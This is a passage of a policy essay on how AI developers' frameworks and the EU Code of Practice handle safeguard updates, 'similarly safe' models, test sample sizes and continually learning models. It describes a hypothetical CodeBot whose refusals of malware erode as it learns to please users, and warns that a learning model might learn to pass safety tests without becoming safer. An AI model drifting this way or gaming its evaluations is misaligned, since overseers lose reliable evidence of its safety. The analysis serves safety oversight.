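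Anthropic promises to keep its guards at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers". To show that a retrained guard meets this standard, Anthropic would need to test it and the original classifiers against the same attacks, and against new attacks adapted to each. The policy mentions continual red-teaming and rewards for people who find weaknesses, but it doesn't specify a comparison or require one before release. Anthropic generally reports noteworthy changes to its safeguards in the next Risk Report, which could be months later.

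In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. Under this rule, retraining alone doesn't trigger a review. A developer could also run stored harmful and harmless prompts through the system after every change to the guard or the model. This takes much less work than a full assessment, and Shire and Kim's results suggest that it would detect many threshold problems.

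### When earlier results can stand in for new ones

If an update barely changes a model, the developer learns little from repeating a month of tests, and doing so leaves its evaluators less time for newer risks. The Code therefore lets developers keep the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, provided it justifies each grouping.

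OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards or stress tests. If a model didn't reach the framework's "High" capability level, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses from it normally need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This rule is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, but it provides no evidence about refusals, which fine-tuning can weaken without making a model more capable.

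The Code has a formal test for whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must meet three conditions for each risk:

1. It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
3. It knows of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that risk has materially increased.

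A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need independent outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-month updates. The developer still has to do its own assessment.

The benchmarks in the second condition apparently measure dangerous capabilities, since lower scores count as safer. A model could meet that condition and still refuse far fewer harmful requests than the reference model. The third condition should exclude such a model, but a developer that hasn't tested refusals may not know of the difference.

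A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as a reference model without a full assessment under the Code, if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

Similar scores on a small test are weak evidence that two models are equally safe. If two models each give harmful responses to 3% of 200 prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so one model could be considerably worse. A developer that wants to show an update hasn't raised a 3% harm rate by more than one percentage point needs about 3,600 prompts per model. That gives an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 5% significance level if the true rate hasn't changed. For a margin of two points, about 900 prompts per model are enough. Automated tests of this size are feasible for many updates, but expert testing on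 that scale usually isn't. The Code calls for a wide safety margin to allow for such measurement errors.

Small differences can also add up. If each of five updates raises the harm rate by half a point, every version looks similar to the one before it, but the last is 2.5 points worse than the original. The Code doesn't explicitly prohibit a developer from using one "similarly safe" model as the reference for the next. Comparing every update with the last fully assessed version would avoid this problem.

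### Models that keep learning after release

All these rules are harder to apply to a model that changes continuously. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) discusses continual learning, in which a model's weights change as people use it. A chatbot that remembers a user's name isn't an example, because the stored memory doesn't change the weights and the developer can delete it. The article says that continual learning isn't yet used at scale in frontier models, but predicts strong commercial pressure to adopt it.

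Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' corrections. Evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, and the developer releases it. Some users then object to refusals, often for legitimate reasons such as security testing. CodeBot learns that agreeing makes users more satisfied, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less often. The evaluators' report no longer describes the system in use, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot or released a new version.

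The Code's rule about assessing deliberate changes before release is hard to apply here because each change reaches users as soon as the model learns it, and each may be too small on its own to count as material. The article proposes four responses.

**Drift bounds** would limit how far a model can move from its tested state before it must be evaluated again. Measuring drift in behaviour is more direct than measuring it in the weights, where a large change may have little effect on safety and a small one may weaken refusals. But slow changes in behaviour are hard to detect from one week to the next. If the harm rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, a tester would need about 160,000 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting one week's change. Detecting the total change after 26 weeks, from 1% to 3.6%, would take about 520 prompts per version.

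**Update logs** would record what the model learned and when. They would help investigators find the cause of a problem, but wouldn't prevent it.

Compartmentalisation would keep the parts of a model responsible for safe behaviour fixed while other parts learned. In current models, the same weights are used for safe behaviour and for learning new things, so this would need a new design.

Continuous certification would let regulators monitor a model's behaviour constantly instead of approving it once. But a model that learns from every conversation would also learn from the tests, and might learn to pass them without becoming safer. Testing a frozen copy would keep the test prompts out of the live model's training, but each result would apply only to that copy.

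The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms that produce refusals remain intact after each update, which could reveal a decline before the model's behaviour changed. Researchers don't yet have reliable tools for this, and any tools may need retesting as the model changes, as Duan's probes did after fine-tuning.

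A developer could avoid much of the problem by grouping the model's learned updates into batches and testing each batch before release. The model would adapt more slowly, but users would again get the version that evaluators had tested.
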